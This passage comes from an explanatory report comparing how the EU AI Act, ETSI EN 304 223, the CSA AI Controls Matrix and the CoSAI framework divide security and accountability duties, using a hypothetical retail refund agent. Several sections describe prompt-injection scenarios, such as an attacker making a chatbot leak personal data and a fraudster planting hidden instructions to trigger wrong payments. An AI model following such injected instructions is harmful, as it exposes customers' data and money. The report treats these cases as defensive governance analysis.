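The EU AI Act uses different roles. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under their own name. SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

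Lewis Silkin equates Developers with providers and System Operators with deployers, which is useful shorthand, but the roles do not match exactly. An organisation becomes a Developer by creating or adapting a system, whereas a provider must also market the system or put it into service under its own name. If the retailer commissions a contractor to build the refund agent, the contractor is a Developer, but the retailer is probably the provider. The retailer is also the deployer once it uses the agent. Data Custodians do not clearly correspond to either providers or deployers.

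ETSI notes that System Operators can become providers "if they make changes to the system". The Act is narrower than that. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the EU's official online text, a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three cases:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
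- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A refund agent is probably not high-risk. The high-risk fields include employment, education and access to essential services, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. But if the retailer bought a general-purpose assistant for its office staff and adapted it to sift job applications, the retailer could become the provider of a high-risk system, with much heavier duties than a deployer has.

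The assistant's original supplier would then no longer be the provider of that system, but would have to help the retailer comply. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. However, the supplier doesn't owe the retailer cooperation or documents if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The retailer should therefore read the supplier's terms before changing the assistant's purpose.

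None of these duties applies yet. Article 25 belongs to the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI used in products that EU safety law already covers, for example as a safety component.

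AI systems on the market before the relevant date have a grace period as long as their design does not change significantly. Deciding what counts as significant could be difficult for systems that developers update often. In June 2026 the AI Office, the EU body that helps to enforce the Act, was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

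Conforming to EN 304 223 does not appear to create a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act. ETSI describes the standard as positioned to support the Act's cybersecurity provisions, but the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), does not link it to any EU directive or regulation. The 2026 amendments highlight another route, in which a high-risk system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

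The ETSI standard could still matter in a dispute. Lewis Silkin expects regulators and claimants to turn to the nearly identical British code after an incident, even though that code is voluntary.

### What the standard offers for agents

EN 304 223 contains no requirements specific to AI agents, but several of its general provisions are useful for them. The most important is 5.1.2-6, which applies when an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources. It requires Developers and System Operators to grant the AI system only the permissions it needs to function (the principle of least privilege) and to assess the risks of those permissions. The refund agent, for example, would have a payment credential that can refund an existing order but cannot send money to a new account, which limits the damage if an attacker takes control of the agent's reasoning.

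ETSI only recommends building in the capability for human oversight, but it requires technical measures to support that oversight if an organisation relies on it to control a risk (5.1.4-3). The retailer relies on staff to approve refunds above $200, so somebody has to build, verify and maintain a mechanism for that approval. This is more demanding than ISO/IEC 42001, where the risk plan could list a written instruction to the agent as a control. An assessor could reasonably reject that instruction under ETSI's wording, because it does not technically prevent the agent from paying.

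System Operators must also log system and user actions (5.4.2-1), but analysing those logs for unexpected behaviour is only a recommendation. A retailer that logged every refund could therefore conform even if nobody read the logs until a customer complained.

The gaps are clearer for agents that can act on their own. The standard sets no autonomy levels and does not require a spending limit, a separate identity for each agent or a way to stop an agent mid-task. It does not cover one agent delegating work to another. The introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks, but no provision names it, so the retailer would have to address it under the general duties to analyse threats and withstand attacks.

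ETSI's supporting documents may not fill these gaps soon. The examples ETSI cites from its implementation guide include chatbots, a fraud detector and a legal research tool, but no agent that moves money. ETSI (2026) also announced a report applying the principles to generative AI, focusing on deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright.

### How an assessor would check conformity

EN 304 223 lists requirements but no method for testing them. A companion document on conformity assessment, TS 104 216, is meant to provide one. In January 2026 wired-gov, a site that carries British government news, reported that TS 104 216 was still in development, and ETSI does not appear to have published it since. Until it does, two assessors could test the same system in quite different ways.

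An assessor can easily check some provisions, such as whether a company has published a vulnerability policy or whether a developer has released cryptographic hashes, which are short codes used to check whether a file has changed. Other provisions require judgement. To decide whether a refund agent can withstand adversarial attacks, the assessor needs to know which attacks to try, how many times to try each one and how many successes to tolerate. The standard gives no figures for the number of attempts or the number of successes to tolerate.

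A single assessment also becomes outdated when the model changes. In January 2026 ETSI published a separate specification, TS 104 008, for continuously assessing AI systems that change over time. Its main purpose is to support compliance with the EU AI Act, according to CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment*. For now, a retailer that wants to show a business customer that it follows EN 304 223 could record who is responsible for each of the 72 provisions and attach the evidence. For the 23 joint provisions, it would also need to agree with the model provider on who does what.

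## The AI Controls Matrix: 247 controls divided among five kinds of organisation

The AI Controls Matrix, from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), divides duties in more detail than ETSI's standard. It is a free, voluntary catalogue of controls for AI systems that run in the cloud. CSA publishes separate guidance for five kinds of organisation on how to implement each control and how an auditor should check it.

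The first version of the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) had 243 control objectives in 18 domains. Version 1.1, from June 2026, has 247, also in 18 domains, as CSA analyst Bregkou (2026) explains in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*. A control objective specifies a result but not the method. For example, one objective is to conduct independent assessments at least once a year, and the organisation chooses the assessor and the tests.

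### What the controls cover

The table sorts the 18 domains into the five areas and gives some control counts. The count for model security comes from Bregkou, who also refers to a data control numbered 24, so the data domain has at least 24 controls. The other counts come from Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, which lists an earlier version of the matrix, so a few may have changed.

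| Area | Domains, with known control counts |
|---|---|
| Governance | Audit and assurance (6); governance, risk and compliance; human resources; supply chain management, transparency and accountability |
| Data | Data security and privacy (at least 24) |
| Models | Model security (13) |
| Security | Application and interface security (15); encryption and key management (21); data centre security (15); identity and access management; infrastructure security; threat and vulnerability management; endpoint management |
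| Operations | Business continuity (11); change control (9); interoperability; logging and monitoring; incident management |

The matrix focuses most on security, which has seven of the 18 domains. Three of those seven hold 51 controls, about a fifth of the matrix, and encryption has more controls than model security.

This balance reflects the matrix's origins in cloud computing. CSA built it on an older catalogue, whose current edition has 207 controls, according to CSA's *The CSA Cloud Controls Matrix v4.1*. Bregkou describes the AI matrix as a superset of that edition, which implies that only about 40 of the 247 controls were added for AI. Thirteen of these are in the model security domain, and the rest are in older domains such as application security, which now has a control on AI agents. The inherited controls still matter, because a thief who steals the refund agent's payment credential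 can use it without tricking the model.

Bregkou confirms that CSA introduced the Model Security domain in version 1.0 of the matrix, and the domain also appears in Open Security Architecture's listing of version 1.0.3. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) is therefore misleading when it includes "a new Model Security domain" among the June 2026 changes in version 1.1. The confusion is understandable, since CSA also calls the domain "entirely new" when comparing the AI matrix with the cloud one. A company that used the first version does not have to implement a whole new domain.

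CSA has also compared the matrix with other frameworks, control by control. By its count, ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 of the 247 controls, partly covers 97 and omits five. The EU AI Act fully covers 50, partly covers 112 and omits 85.

The ISO/IEC figures seem to overstate how much of the matrix ISO/IEC 42001 covers. The standard has no control group for security, while the matrix has about 36 controls on encryption and data centres alone, including one on the security of cabling. If the standard misses only five controls, CSA must count at least 31 of those 36 as partly or fully covered. It probably matched them to broad requirements such as risk treatment. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may therefore have implemented fewer than 145 of CSA's controls.

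### The five roles

The Cloud Security Alliance defines the roles by what an organisation supplies or uses. The last column applies them to the refund agent.

| Role | What the organisation does | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud service provider | Delivers the infrastructure that hosts AI systems | The cloud platform |
| Model provider | Develops, trains and distributes AI models, including fine-tuned ones | The model provider |
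| Orchestrated service provider | Supplies platforms that connect models to a company's systems and govern their use | Probably the software supplier, whose toolkit lets the model call its tools |
| Application provider | Builds applications on top of models for end users | The retailer, whose engineers built the agent |
| AI customer | Uses AI services, platforms or applications | The retailer, which bought access to the model |

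The retailer holds two roles because it both buys AI and builds with it. If it had bought a finished refund agent, it would be only a customer, and the seller would be the application provider. The payment company has no obvious role, even though it moves the money.

These roles separate the model provider from the retailer's engineers, whereas ETSI's standard classes both as Developers. They also include cloud platforms, which ETSI leaves out. But CSA has no equivalent of ETSI's Data Custodian, so it divides responsibility for data among the five roles.

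CSA's definitions assign responsibility inconsistently. Application providers are "responsible and accountable" for implementing controls in their own infrastructure and products. Cloud providers, orchestrated service providers and customers are described only as responsible, and the definition of a model provider uses neither term. This is probably loose drafting, since the detailed guidelines give model providers many tasks. Still, the definition alone does not show that a retailer's model provider is accountable for anything.

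The roles also apply to whole organisations rather than the people inside them. Some of the detailed guidelines are more specific. For example, when an audit finds a fault, CSA recommends that providers designate a person or team to fix it. For most purposes, though, the retailer would need its own RACI matrix to decide which manager owns a control.

### Five attributes of each control

The matrix is a spreadsheet that classifies every control in five ways. CSA's chief technology officer, Catteddu (2025), in *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix*, describes them as follows:

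- **Control type.** The control is specific to AI, specific to the cloud, or relevant to both.
- **Applicability and ownership.** This attribute shows which providers are responsible for the control, and at which layer of the service: AI operations, the model, orchestrated services or the application.
- **Architectural relevance.** The control may concern physical equipment, networks, computing, storage, applications or data.
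- **Lifecycle relevance.** The phases are preparation, development, evaluation and validation, deployment, delivery and retirement.
- **Threat category.** There are nine threats: model manipulation, data poisoning, disclosure of sensitive data, model theft, service failures, insecure supply chains, insecure apps or plugins, denial of service, and loss of governance or compliance.

An organisation can filter the controls by these attributes. Before launching the refund agent, the retailer might select the controls that application providers own in the deployment phase, then start with those that address insecure apps and plugins.

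A retailer that filtered controls only by the ownership attribute might assume that a control was entirely its suppliers' job when CSA also expects something from the customer. In Catteddu's account, four kinds of provider share responsibility for controls, and the AI customer is not among them. But customers have their own implementation and auditing guidelines.

### How a duty changes from model provider to customer

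Four controls in the audit and assurance domain show how CSA divides work on independent assessment, model risks, data and logs. The table compares CSA's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) and *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026).

| Control | Model provider | AI customer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assessments (A&A-02) | Engage qualified independent assessors at least once a year and after significant changes | Review the provider's assessments and raise any concerns |
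| Risk-based assessment (A&A-03) | Assess the risks of model development, such as poor training data, bias and weak robustness | Verify the provider's statements and compare the system with the business's own risk tolerance |
| Compliance with requirements (A&A-04) | Build compliance checks into model development and the management of training data | Document compliance with data protection law when AI processes sensitive information |
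| Audit management (A&A-05) | Keep evidence such as training datasets, logs of the model's use and test results | Request evidence from the provider and document how the organisation has configured the service |

**Independent assessment.** The provider produces the evidence for the customer to review. The provider's assessors should have expertise in AI and be independent of the teams that build and run the system. Where appropriate, they should also attack the model to test its response. The retailer would obtain their report and look for gaps that matter to a refund agent, such as no tests for instructions hidden in customers' messages. CSA advises the retailer to raise any such gap, but the retailer would need a contract term to insist on a new test.

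**Model risks.** The provider assesses the model's general risks, and the customer assesses the risks of using it in its own business. Suppose a hostile message gets past the model's defences once in 1,000 attempts. That rate might be tolerable for an assistant that drafts emails for staff to check, but not for an agent that can pay out up to $200 unsupervised. Only the retailer can make this judgement, because the provider does not know about the $200 limit.

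Responsibility for data mostly falls to whoever holds it. The model provider is responsible for its training data, and the retailer for the names, addresses and order histories that it sends to the model. CSA explicitly limits the customer's duties mainly to compliant use, rather than compliant development. The boundary is less clear if the provider trains future models on the retailer's messages, so the contract should cover that possibility.

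The model provider's records should make an output traceable to a particular version of the model and its training data. The retailer's records should show how it had configured the service at the time. CSA's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) also tells auditors to check whether the customer collects, centralises and reviews logs of its access to providers' services. ETSI only recommends this kind of review. To investigate a wrong refund, the retailer would need all of these records and the payment company's, because the model's output doesn't prove that any money moved.

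The same pattern applies when an audit finds a fault. The provider should repair it and test the repair, while the customer should track critical repairs and verify that they address the risk in its own system. If the model provider fixed a prompt injection vulnerability, the retailer would need to rerun its own attacks on the refund agent.

The five roles are less distinct in practice than the matrix's structure suggests. For independent assessments, CSA gives model providers, application providers and orchestrated service providers the same six steps, so the main division is between providers and customers. The auditing guidelines distinguish more carefully between types of provider. In CSA's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, the auditor looks for independent evaluations of the model's life cycle and infrastructure. In the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application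 Providers (AP)*, the same control covers the application's user-facing and back-end components.

### Why reviewing the provider's audit is not enough

CSA's two sets of guidelines for customers are not fully consistent on independent assessments. The implementation guidelines give one step for this control, which is to review the provider's assessments. But under the auditing guidelines, an auditor should confirm that the customer does not rely solely on those assessments, and that it conducts or commissions an independent assessment of its own use of AI at least once a year.

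A retailer that followed only the implementation guidelines could therefore fail an audit. It might read its model provider's report carefully every year but never have anyone independent examine the refund agent's instructions, permissions and approval limit.

The auditing guidelines are closer to the control's wording, which is to "conduct" independent assessments, not to read other people's. They also make more sense for the refund agent, because the provider's audit can't cover settings that only the retailer controls, and one of those settings may well cause a wrong payment.

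The cost could be a problem for a small firm that uses AI only to summarise meetings, but CSA lets the customer conduct the assessment itself, as long as the people who manage the AI system do not influence or control it. A board committee or similar body should oversee the assessment. At the retailer, an internal auditor from outside the refund team could probably do the work.

The conflict matters less if the retailer recognises that it is also an application provider, because in that role it should engage qualified independent assessors anyway. But Bregkou advises organisations to select controls according to their role, so a company could reduce its duties by describing itself only as a customer. A partial safeguard is the control on secure software development (AIS-04), under which auditors should ask whether a customer builds applications with AI or only connects to a provider's service,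 and who manages the prompts and deployment.

### Controls for the refund agent

Several controls in the application security domain bear directly on agents. The auditing guidelines for customers show what an auditor would look for:

- **Input validation (AIS-09).** The customer has safeguards against hostile inputs that suit its own system, and tests them regularly with simulated attacks.
- **Output validation (AIS-10).** The customer checks what the AI system produces, including cases of "excessive agency", in which a system has more freedom to act than it should.
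- **Security boundaries for agents (AIS-11).** The customer has a policy on agents, trains its staff, approves particular tools after a risk assessment, and monitors their use.

The guidelines also tell auditors to confirm that customers test for prompt injection or misuse. ETSI's provisions are less specific.

Output validation is the control that best fits the retailer's $200 limit. Its wording covers blocking outputs that break the organisation's policies, which includes a program that stops the agent's request for a $350 payment. An auditor could test the control by submitting a fake request above the limit.

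The control on agent boundaries is less useful to the retailer, despite its title. CSA's checks for customers seem designed for a company whose employees use agents that somebody else built. None of them covers a spending limit, a separate identity for the agent or a way to stop it. A retailer could write a policy, train its staff and monitor the agent without putting any technical limit on what the agent can pay.

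### The questionnaire and the STAR registry

An organisation can report how it implements the matrix by completing the AI Consensus Assessment Initiative Questionnaire, or AI-CAIQ. Version 1.1 has 320 questions. For each control, the organisation answers one or more questions and justifies its answers with evidence, according to CSA's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). An organisation can also use the questionnaire to find its own gaps or send it to a supplier.

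CSA's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) allows an organisation to answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if it documents the gaps, a repair plan and a target date. This encourages companies to disclose small faults, but a buyer who only counts the answers will miss them. Companies should also document where their responsibility ends and the customer's begins for each relevant control. This part may be the most useful to the retailer, because it shows which duties the provider believes it has passed on.

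CSA publishes completed questionnaires in its STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk) registry, which it originally created for cloud services. CSA's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* sets out the two levels of STAR for AI, the part of the programme that uses the AI matrix.

**Level 1** is a self-assessment. The company submits the AI-CAIQ, and no outside auditor checks it. The company can also put its answers through Valid-AI-ted, an automated tool that scores them, suggests improvements and awards a badge.

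**Level 2** requires an outside audit and a questionnaire that has gone through Valid-AI-ted. The audit can follow ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, both, or SOC 2, a type of report on a service company's controls.

Level 2 has changed since CSA launched it on 20 November 2025 and named Microsoft and Zendesk as the first organisations to achieve it (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). At launch, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which required an independent auditor to examine its management system. It also had to complete a questionnaire about the matrix's controls, but its answers needed only an automated score.

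In March 2026 CSA published *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification*, which covers audits against the matrix as part of an ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 assessment. CSA's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) adds a scale for judging how well an organisation manages its controls. A current Level 2 listing can therefore be much stronger evidence than one from 2025.

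The table shows what a buyer can reasonably infer from each kind of listing.

| Listing | Who checked it | What a buyer may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Only the company | The company has made detailed public statements about its controls |
| Level 1 with a Valid-AI-ted badge | An automated tool | The written answers passed the tool's scoring |
| Level 2 under the 2025 rules | An auditor for the management system, and an automated tool for the questionnaire | The company has an audited process for managing AI, but its answers about individual controls may be unaudited |
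| Level 2 under the current rules | An independent auditor or assessment firm | Someone outside the company has assessed it against the matrix, within the scope of the audit |

The badge is weak evidence that a control works, because the tool scores a company's submission and the company can revise its answers and try again. When CSA launched the tool for cloud questionnaires, it offered members unlimited submissions and non-members ten resubmissions, according to CSA's *Valid-AI-ted*. Repeated attempts may lead a company to improve its controls, or only to describe them better.

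CSA's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* explains that a company can reach Level 2 through ISO/IEC 27001 without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its security management would then have been audited, but it might not have a certified system for managing AI. CSA describes the route that combines both standards as the broadest.

Companies can also display certificates from other schemes in the registry, such as ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. A buyer should therefore check that a company has a STAR for AI level and which service that level covers.

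It also helps to check which version of the questionnaire the company completed. In October 2025 the registry accepted version 1.0.2 for Level 1, according to CSA's *Filling in the AI‑CAIQ* (2025), so older listings may not reflect the current matrix. The same number can also refer to different controls in different versions. AIS-08 is input validation in Open Security Architecture's listing of version 1.0.3 but covers the security of software interfaces in version 1.1. A buyer comparing two suppliers should therefore match their answers by control title.

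If the retailer's model provider had a current Level 2 listing, the listing could answer many of the retailer's questions about the provider's security. The retailer would still need to test the refund agent, because the provider's auditor would have had no reason to examine it. A business customer could in turn ask the retailer for the same kind of evidence, in the form of an AI-CAIQ that the retailer completes as an application provider.

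## The CoSAI framework: one accountable party for each component

The central rule of the AI Shared Responsibility Framework from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is that each component of an AI system should have exactly one accountable party. This is stricter than the approach of ETSI, which often gives one duty to two parties, or the Cloud Security Alliance, which gives each of five parties its own version of a control.

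CoSAI is a project of OASIS Open, an international open source and standards consortium (OASIS Open, *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing*, 2025). Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM contributed to the framework, according to CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026). Most of these companies sell AI or the computing behind it, so suppliers had a large role in dividing duties between suppliers and customers. CoSAI's governing board approved version 1.0 of the framework on 26 May 2026 as guidance, not a formal standard, and it comes with no certificate.

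CoSAI presents the framework as a companion to NIST's outcomes and ISO/IEC's management system, and suggests that it can satisfy clause 5.3 of ISO/IEC 42001. That claim seems too strong, because CoSAI assigns neither of the two duties that the clause names. The framework fits control A.10.2 better, which covers dividing duties between organisations.

### Five layers and eight kinds of actor

Microsoft divides AI systems into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application that calls it, and the way people use it. CoSAI added layers for information and for the model's supply chain, and widened the usage layer to include business rules and regulation.

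| Layer | What it covers | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Business and usage | Policy, compliance, staff training | The $200 limit |
| 2. Information | Data governance, access to data, staff use of outside AI tools | Which customer records the agent may read |
| 3. Application | The software built around the model, including an agent's boundaries | The agent's instructions and its link to the payment service |
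| 4. Platform | The services that host and run the model | The cloud platform |
| 5. Model provider | Training data, model development, known weaknesses | The language model that the retailer buys |

Requirements pass down from the top. The retailer's managers set the $200 limit in layer 1, and its engineers then have to build the check in layer 3.

CoSAI also defines eight kinds of actor, which it calls personas.

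| Actor | In the refund case |
|---|---|
| Model provider | The model provider |
| AI model serving | Probably the cloud platform, which runs the model |
| AI platform provider | The cloud platform |
| Agentic platform and framework provider | The software supplier |
| Application developer | The retailer's engineers |
| Data provider | Whoever supplies the order data, and the model provider's sources of training data |
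| AI system users | Customer-service staff and customers |
| AI system governance | The retailer's managers |

CoSAI's governance actor covers risk officers, compliance teams and boards, so the framework includes the organisational function inside a company, unlike the Cloud Security Alliance's five roles. The payment company again has no obvious place in the framework.

The detailed tables are coarser. One of their five columns, "End User/Organization", combines the people who use a system with the managers who govern it. If the tables make this group accountable for training staff, the retailer still has to decide whether that means the head of customer service or the finance director. A template for a governance committee, with an executive sponsor and a lead for each layer, helps a little.

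### How duties move with what the customer buys

CoSAI keeps the three cloud arrangements, which for AI are a managed application (such as ChatGPT), a managed platform (such as AWS Bedrock) and raw infrastructure. It adds a fourth, a specialised platform for building agents. The table shows the customer's share of the work in the first three.

| Layer | Managed application | Managed platform | Raw infrastructure |
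|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Policies and user training | All governance, compliance and training | Primary ownership |
| Information | Data governance and classification | Data governance and privacy controls | Ownership of the layer, with isolation from the provider |
| Application | Configuration and business rules | Design, safety systems and secure integration | Ownership of the layer |
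| Platform | Choice of model, if offered | Choice of model, decisions on fine-tuning | Operating system, model serving, guardrails and monitoring |
| Model provider | Nothing | Evaluation of the model and its vendor | Procurement, licensing, deployment and safety |

An agent platform further divides responsibility between its supplier and the customer. The supplier provides the engine that coordinates the agent's steps, a catalogue of tools and a way to override the agent. The customer defines the agent's boundaries, selects the tools and decides when a person must step in. For the refund agent, the software supplier would be accountable for whether the pause function works, and the retailer for whether a $350 payment triggers it.

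Few systems fit entirely in one column. The retailer, for example, gets its model and agent toolkit from different suppliers, so it would need to classify each component separately, as CoSAI advises.

### The leaked-data example

In CoSAI's main example, an attacker uses prompt injection to get past the safeguards of a customer-facing chatbot and extracts personal data from a connected database. CoSAI traces accountability to four parties:

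- The model provider answers for the base model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The platform provider answers for protections in the infrastructure, such as isolating one customer's processes from another's, which limit how far the damage spreads.
- The application developer answers for guardrails, input checks and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
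- The deploying organisation answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and having procedures for incidents.

If a customer persuaded the refund agent to reveal other people's addresses, the retailer, which holds the last two positions, could not blame the model alone, because its own engineers should have limited the agent to the order under discussion. The model provider would also be partly responsible. Both companies would have an easier excuse under ETSI's joint duty.

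The model provider's duty is vaguer than it looks because CoSAI doesn't set a level of resistance that a model must reach. A provider that had published its model's weaknesses could argue that it had met this duty.

CoSAI also does not name who would detect, contain and repair the leak in this example, though it requires the deploying organisation to have response procedures. Instead, an appendix provides a prompt for putting that question to a language model along with the framework. The retailer would do better to settle the question with its suppliers in advance.

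### Who answers for each prompt

A prompt is text that a model receives, and an agent's prompts come from several sources. The next table shows who CoSAI holds accountable for the state of each input. "Customer" means the organisation that buys the service, so in the refund case it is the retailer, not the shopper.

| Type of prompt | Raw infrastructure | Platform | Managed application |
|---|---|---|---|
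| User input | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Agent planning | Customer | Agent supplier | Application developer |
| Tool calls | Customer | Agent supplier | Application developer |
| Coordination of several steps | Customer | Agent supplier | Application developer |
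| Built-in safety prompts | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

The table is useful because the same attack can arrive by different routes. If a fraudster types hidden instructions into a message to the refund agent, they count as user input and the retailer is accountable. If the fraudster plants them in a document the agent later looks up, accountability on a managed platform is "Shared", and CoSAI doesn't explain how it is split.

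Accountability for tool calls is harder to assign. On a platform, CoSAI makes the software supplier accountable for the prompts behind them, but another of its tables makes the application developer accountable for plugins and data connections. If the agent requests $2,000 from the payment service instead of $20, the toolkit may have garbled the amount, or the retailer's engineers may have described the refund tool badly. A contract between the two companies should treat these as separate faults.

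### Autonomy levels

CoSAI uses six levels, adapted from the car industry's scale for self-driving vehicles, to grade how much an agent may do without a person. None of the three earlier frameworks grades this.

| Level | The person's role | What the agent may do | CoSAI's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, no automation | Does everything | Provide information | Search |
| L1, human-initiated | Starts each action | Take single steps | Code completion |
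| L2, human-approved | Approves plans | Act after approval | Drafting documents |
| L3, human-supervised | Monitors actively | Act within guardrails | Automated testing |
| L4, human-on-loop | Handles exceptions | Act alone in one domain | Scheduled reports |
| L5, full autonomy | Reviews afterwards | Make decisions across domains | Research agents |

The refund agent's level depends on the size of the refund and whether staff are watching. Above $200 it works at L2, because a person approves each payment. Below $200 it works at L3 while customer-service staff are watching, and arguably at L4 at night if nobody is. CoSAI expects an organisation to classify each agent, so the cautious choice is the highest level at which the agent ever acts.

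Reavis (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance's chief executive, raises this problem about a similar scale, which CoSAI cites. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, he asks whether one system might need different levels for different actions. He also argues that autonomy alone does not determine risk, since an agent that makes easily reversible changes is less dangerous than one that moves money. CoSAI's own examples support his argument, because an agent that produces scheduled reports at L4 can probably do less harm than a refund agent at L3.

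The two scales also use the same numbers for different things. On Reavis's scale, a Level 1 agent needs approval for every action, and a Level 5 agent can set its own goals. He considers Level 5 unsuitable for businesses today because the necessary controls do not exist. CoSAI's L5 requires only that people review decisions afterwards, and CoSAI lists evidence for that level as though it expects companies to use it. A contract that mentions "Level 5" should therefore name the scale.

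### How accountability and evidence change with autonomy

As an agent gains autonomy, CoSAI asks for more evidence and moves accountability for the agent's behaviour from the user to the developer, and then partly to the supplier of the agent platform.

| Levels | Who answers for the agent's behaviour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L0–L1 | The user or organisation | A record of which tools the agent may use, and ordinary logs |
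| L2–L3 | The application developer | The above, plus proof that approvals (L2) or guardrails (L3) work, records of the agent's reasoning and attempts to cross its boundaries, and quarterly tests of the human override |
| L4–L5 | The application developer and the agent supplier | The above, plus regular reviews of permissions, full logs of actions, shutdown tests every month or after each deployment, and tests of every escalation procedure |

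At L5, organisations should also monitor the agent continuously and stage attacks on its decision-making at least once a quarter.

When people make fewer of the decisions, more depends on the software. At L1, a clerk starts each refund and can catch a bad one. At L3, nobody checks individual refunds before they go out, so the developer's guardrails have to stop the bad ones.

But the company that deploys an agent usually chooses its level. If the retailer stops watching small refunds overnight, it moves the agent from L3 to L4, and the software supplier becomes partly accountable because of a decision it did not make and may not know about. The retailer remains accountable for the agent's boundaries and for the means of intervention. CoSAI recommends contract clauses on accountability at L5, but in the refund case they would be useful from L4, where an outside company first has to answer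 for what the agent does. The earlier shift in accountability, from organisation to developer, happens inside the retailer.

The evidence is the framework's most practical contribution on agents. Unlike ETSI, CoSAI expects an L4 agent to have a shutdown switch that somebody tests regularly. The agent's reasoning may be hard to get, though. The retailer can record it only if the model provider exposes it, and CoSAI's list of what to log includes reasoning only "if available".

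### Five tiers of intervention

CoSAI requires every autonomous agent to have a means of immediate human intervention, and gives an example with five tiers. The developer builds this mechanism, and the organisation is accountable for the rules on using it and for training staff.

| Tier | Trigger | Response time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, soft guidance | Minor breach of a threshold | No fixed time | Automated |
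| T2, active redirection | Agent is approaching a boundary | 5 minutes | AI operations staff |
| T3, pause and review | Breach of policy | 1 minute | Senior AI operations staff |
| T4, immediate halt | Safety violation | 10 seconds | Incident commander |
| T5, emergency shutdown | Existential risk | Immediate | Security chief or executive |

The tiers grade events rather than agents, so one agent may need all five. For the refund agent, T1 might be an automatic policy reminder after a slightly late refund, and T3 might be a pause after the agent pays the same customer three times.

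An incident commander can hardly read an alert, understand it and halt an agent within ten seconds, and the agent could make several payments in that time. A program would have to stop the agent under authority the commander had delegated beforehand, and the commander would then decide when to restart it. The order of the tiers is a little odd, because an agent that has already breached a threshold gets a gentler response than one that is only nearing a boundary. CoSAI offers the table as an example, so the retailer can write its own.

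### Testing the one-party rule

CoSAI's tables of components cover 17 items, from user training to computing infrastructure, and each item has exactly one accountable party.

Some of CoSAI's assignments are strange. For fine-tuning (training a model further for a particular use), it makes the model provider accountable and the application developer responsible. If the retailer's engineers fine-tuned the model on badly chosen refund records, the model provider would be accountable for the result. Elsewhere, CoSAI lists fine-tuning decisions as the customer's job.

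Outside those tables, the rule often gives way:

- **Operating models.** The summary table has 20 entries for the customer, covering five layers and four arrangements. Eleven of them are "Shared". The provider's entry is "Provider-managed" in all 20 cases, including seven where the customer supposedly owns the whole layer and the provider offers no default controls.
- **Evidence by layer.** Three of the five layers have two accountable parties. For the application layer, they are the application developer and the agent supplier.
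- **Retrieved documents.** Accountability on a managed platform is shared.
- **High autonomy.** At L4 and L5, the developer and the agent supplier share accountability for the agent's behaviour.

Chuvala (2026), a consultant who builds on Anthropic's models, found two accountable parties at the platform layer when one company hosts the application and another hosts the model. In *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, Chuvala argues that this need not break the rule of one accountable party for each component, because a layer contains many components. The rule holds if the application's uptime and the model's availability count as separate activities.

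That defence works for the layers but not for high autonomy. An agent's behaviour is exactly what a company wants somebody to answer for, and CoSAI does not divide it further. The retailer and its software supplier could divide it themselves. For example, the supplier could answer for passing every payment request to the approval check, and the retailer for what the check allows.

CoSAI adds to the confusion by using L1 to L5 for both the layers and the upper autonomy levels, so "L4 evidence" could mean either a cloud platform's security report or a shutdown test.

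The framework also leaves consequences to law, contracts and company policy. Suppose a weakness in the model lets a fraudster take $5,000. Under CoSAI, the model provider is accountable for that weakness, but this does not entitle the retailer to recover the money. The retailer may also have to compensate its own customers whatever its suppliers did, as the airline did in the Canadian chatbot case. CoSAI acknowledges the gap and advises organisations to cover remedies in their contracts at each boundary between layers.

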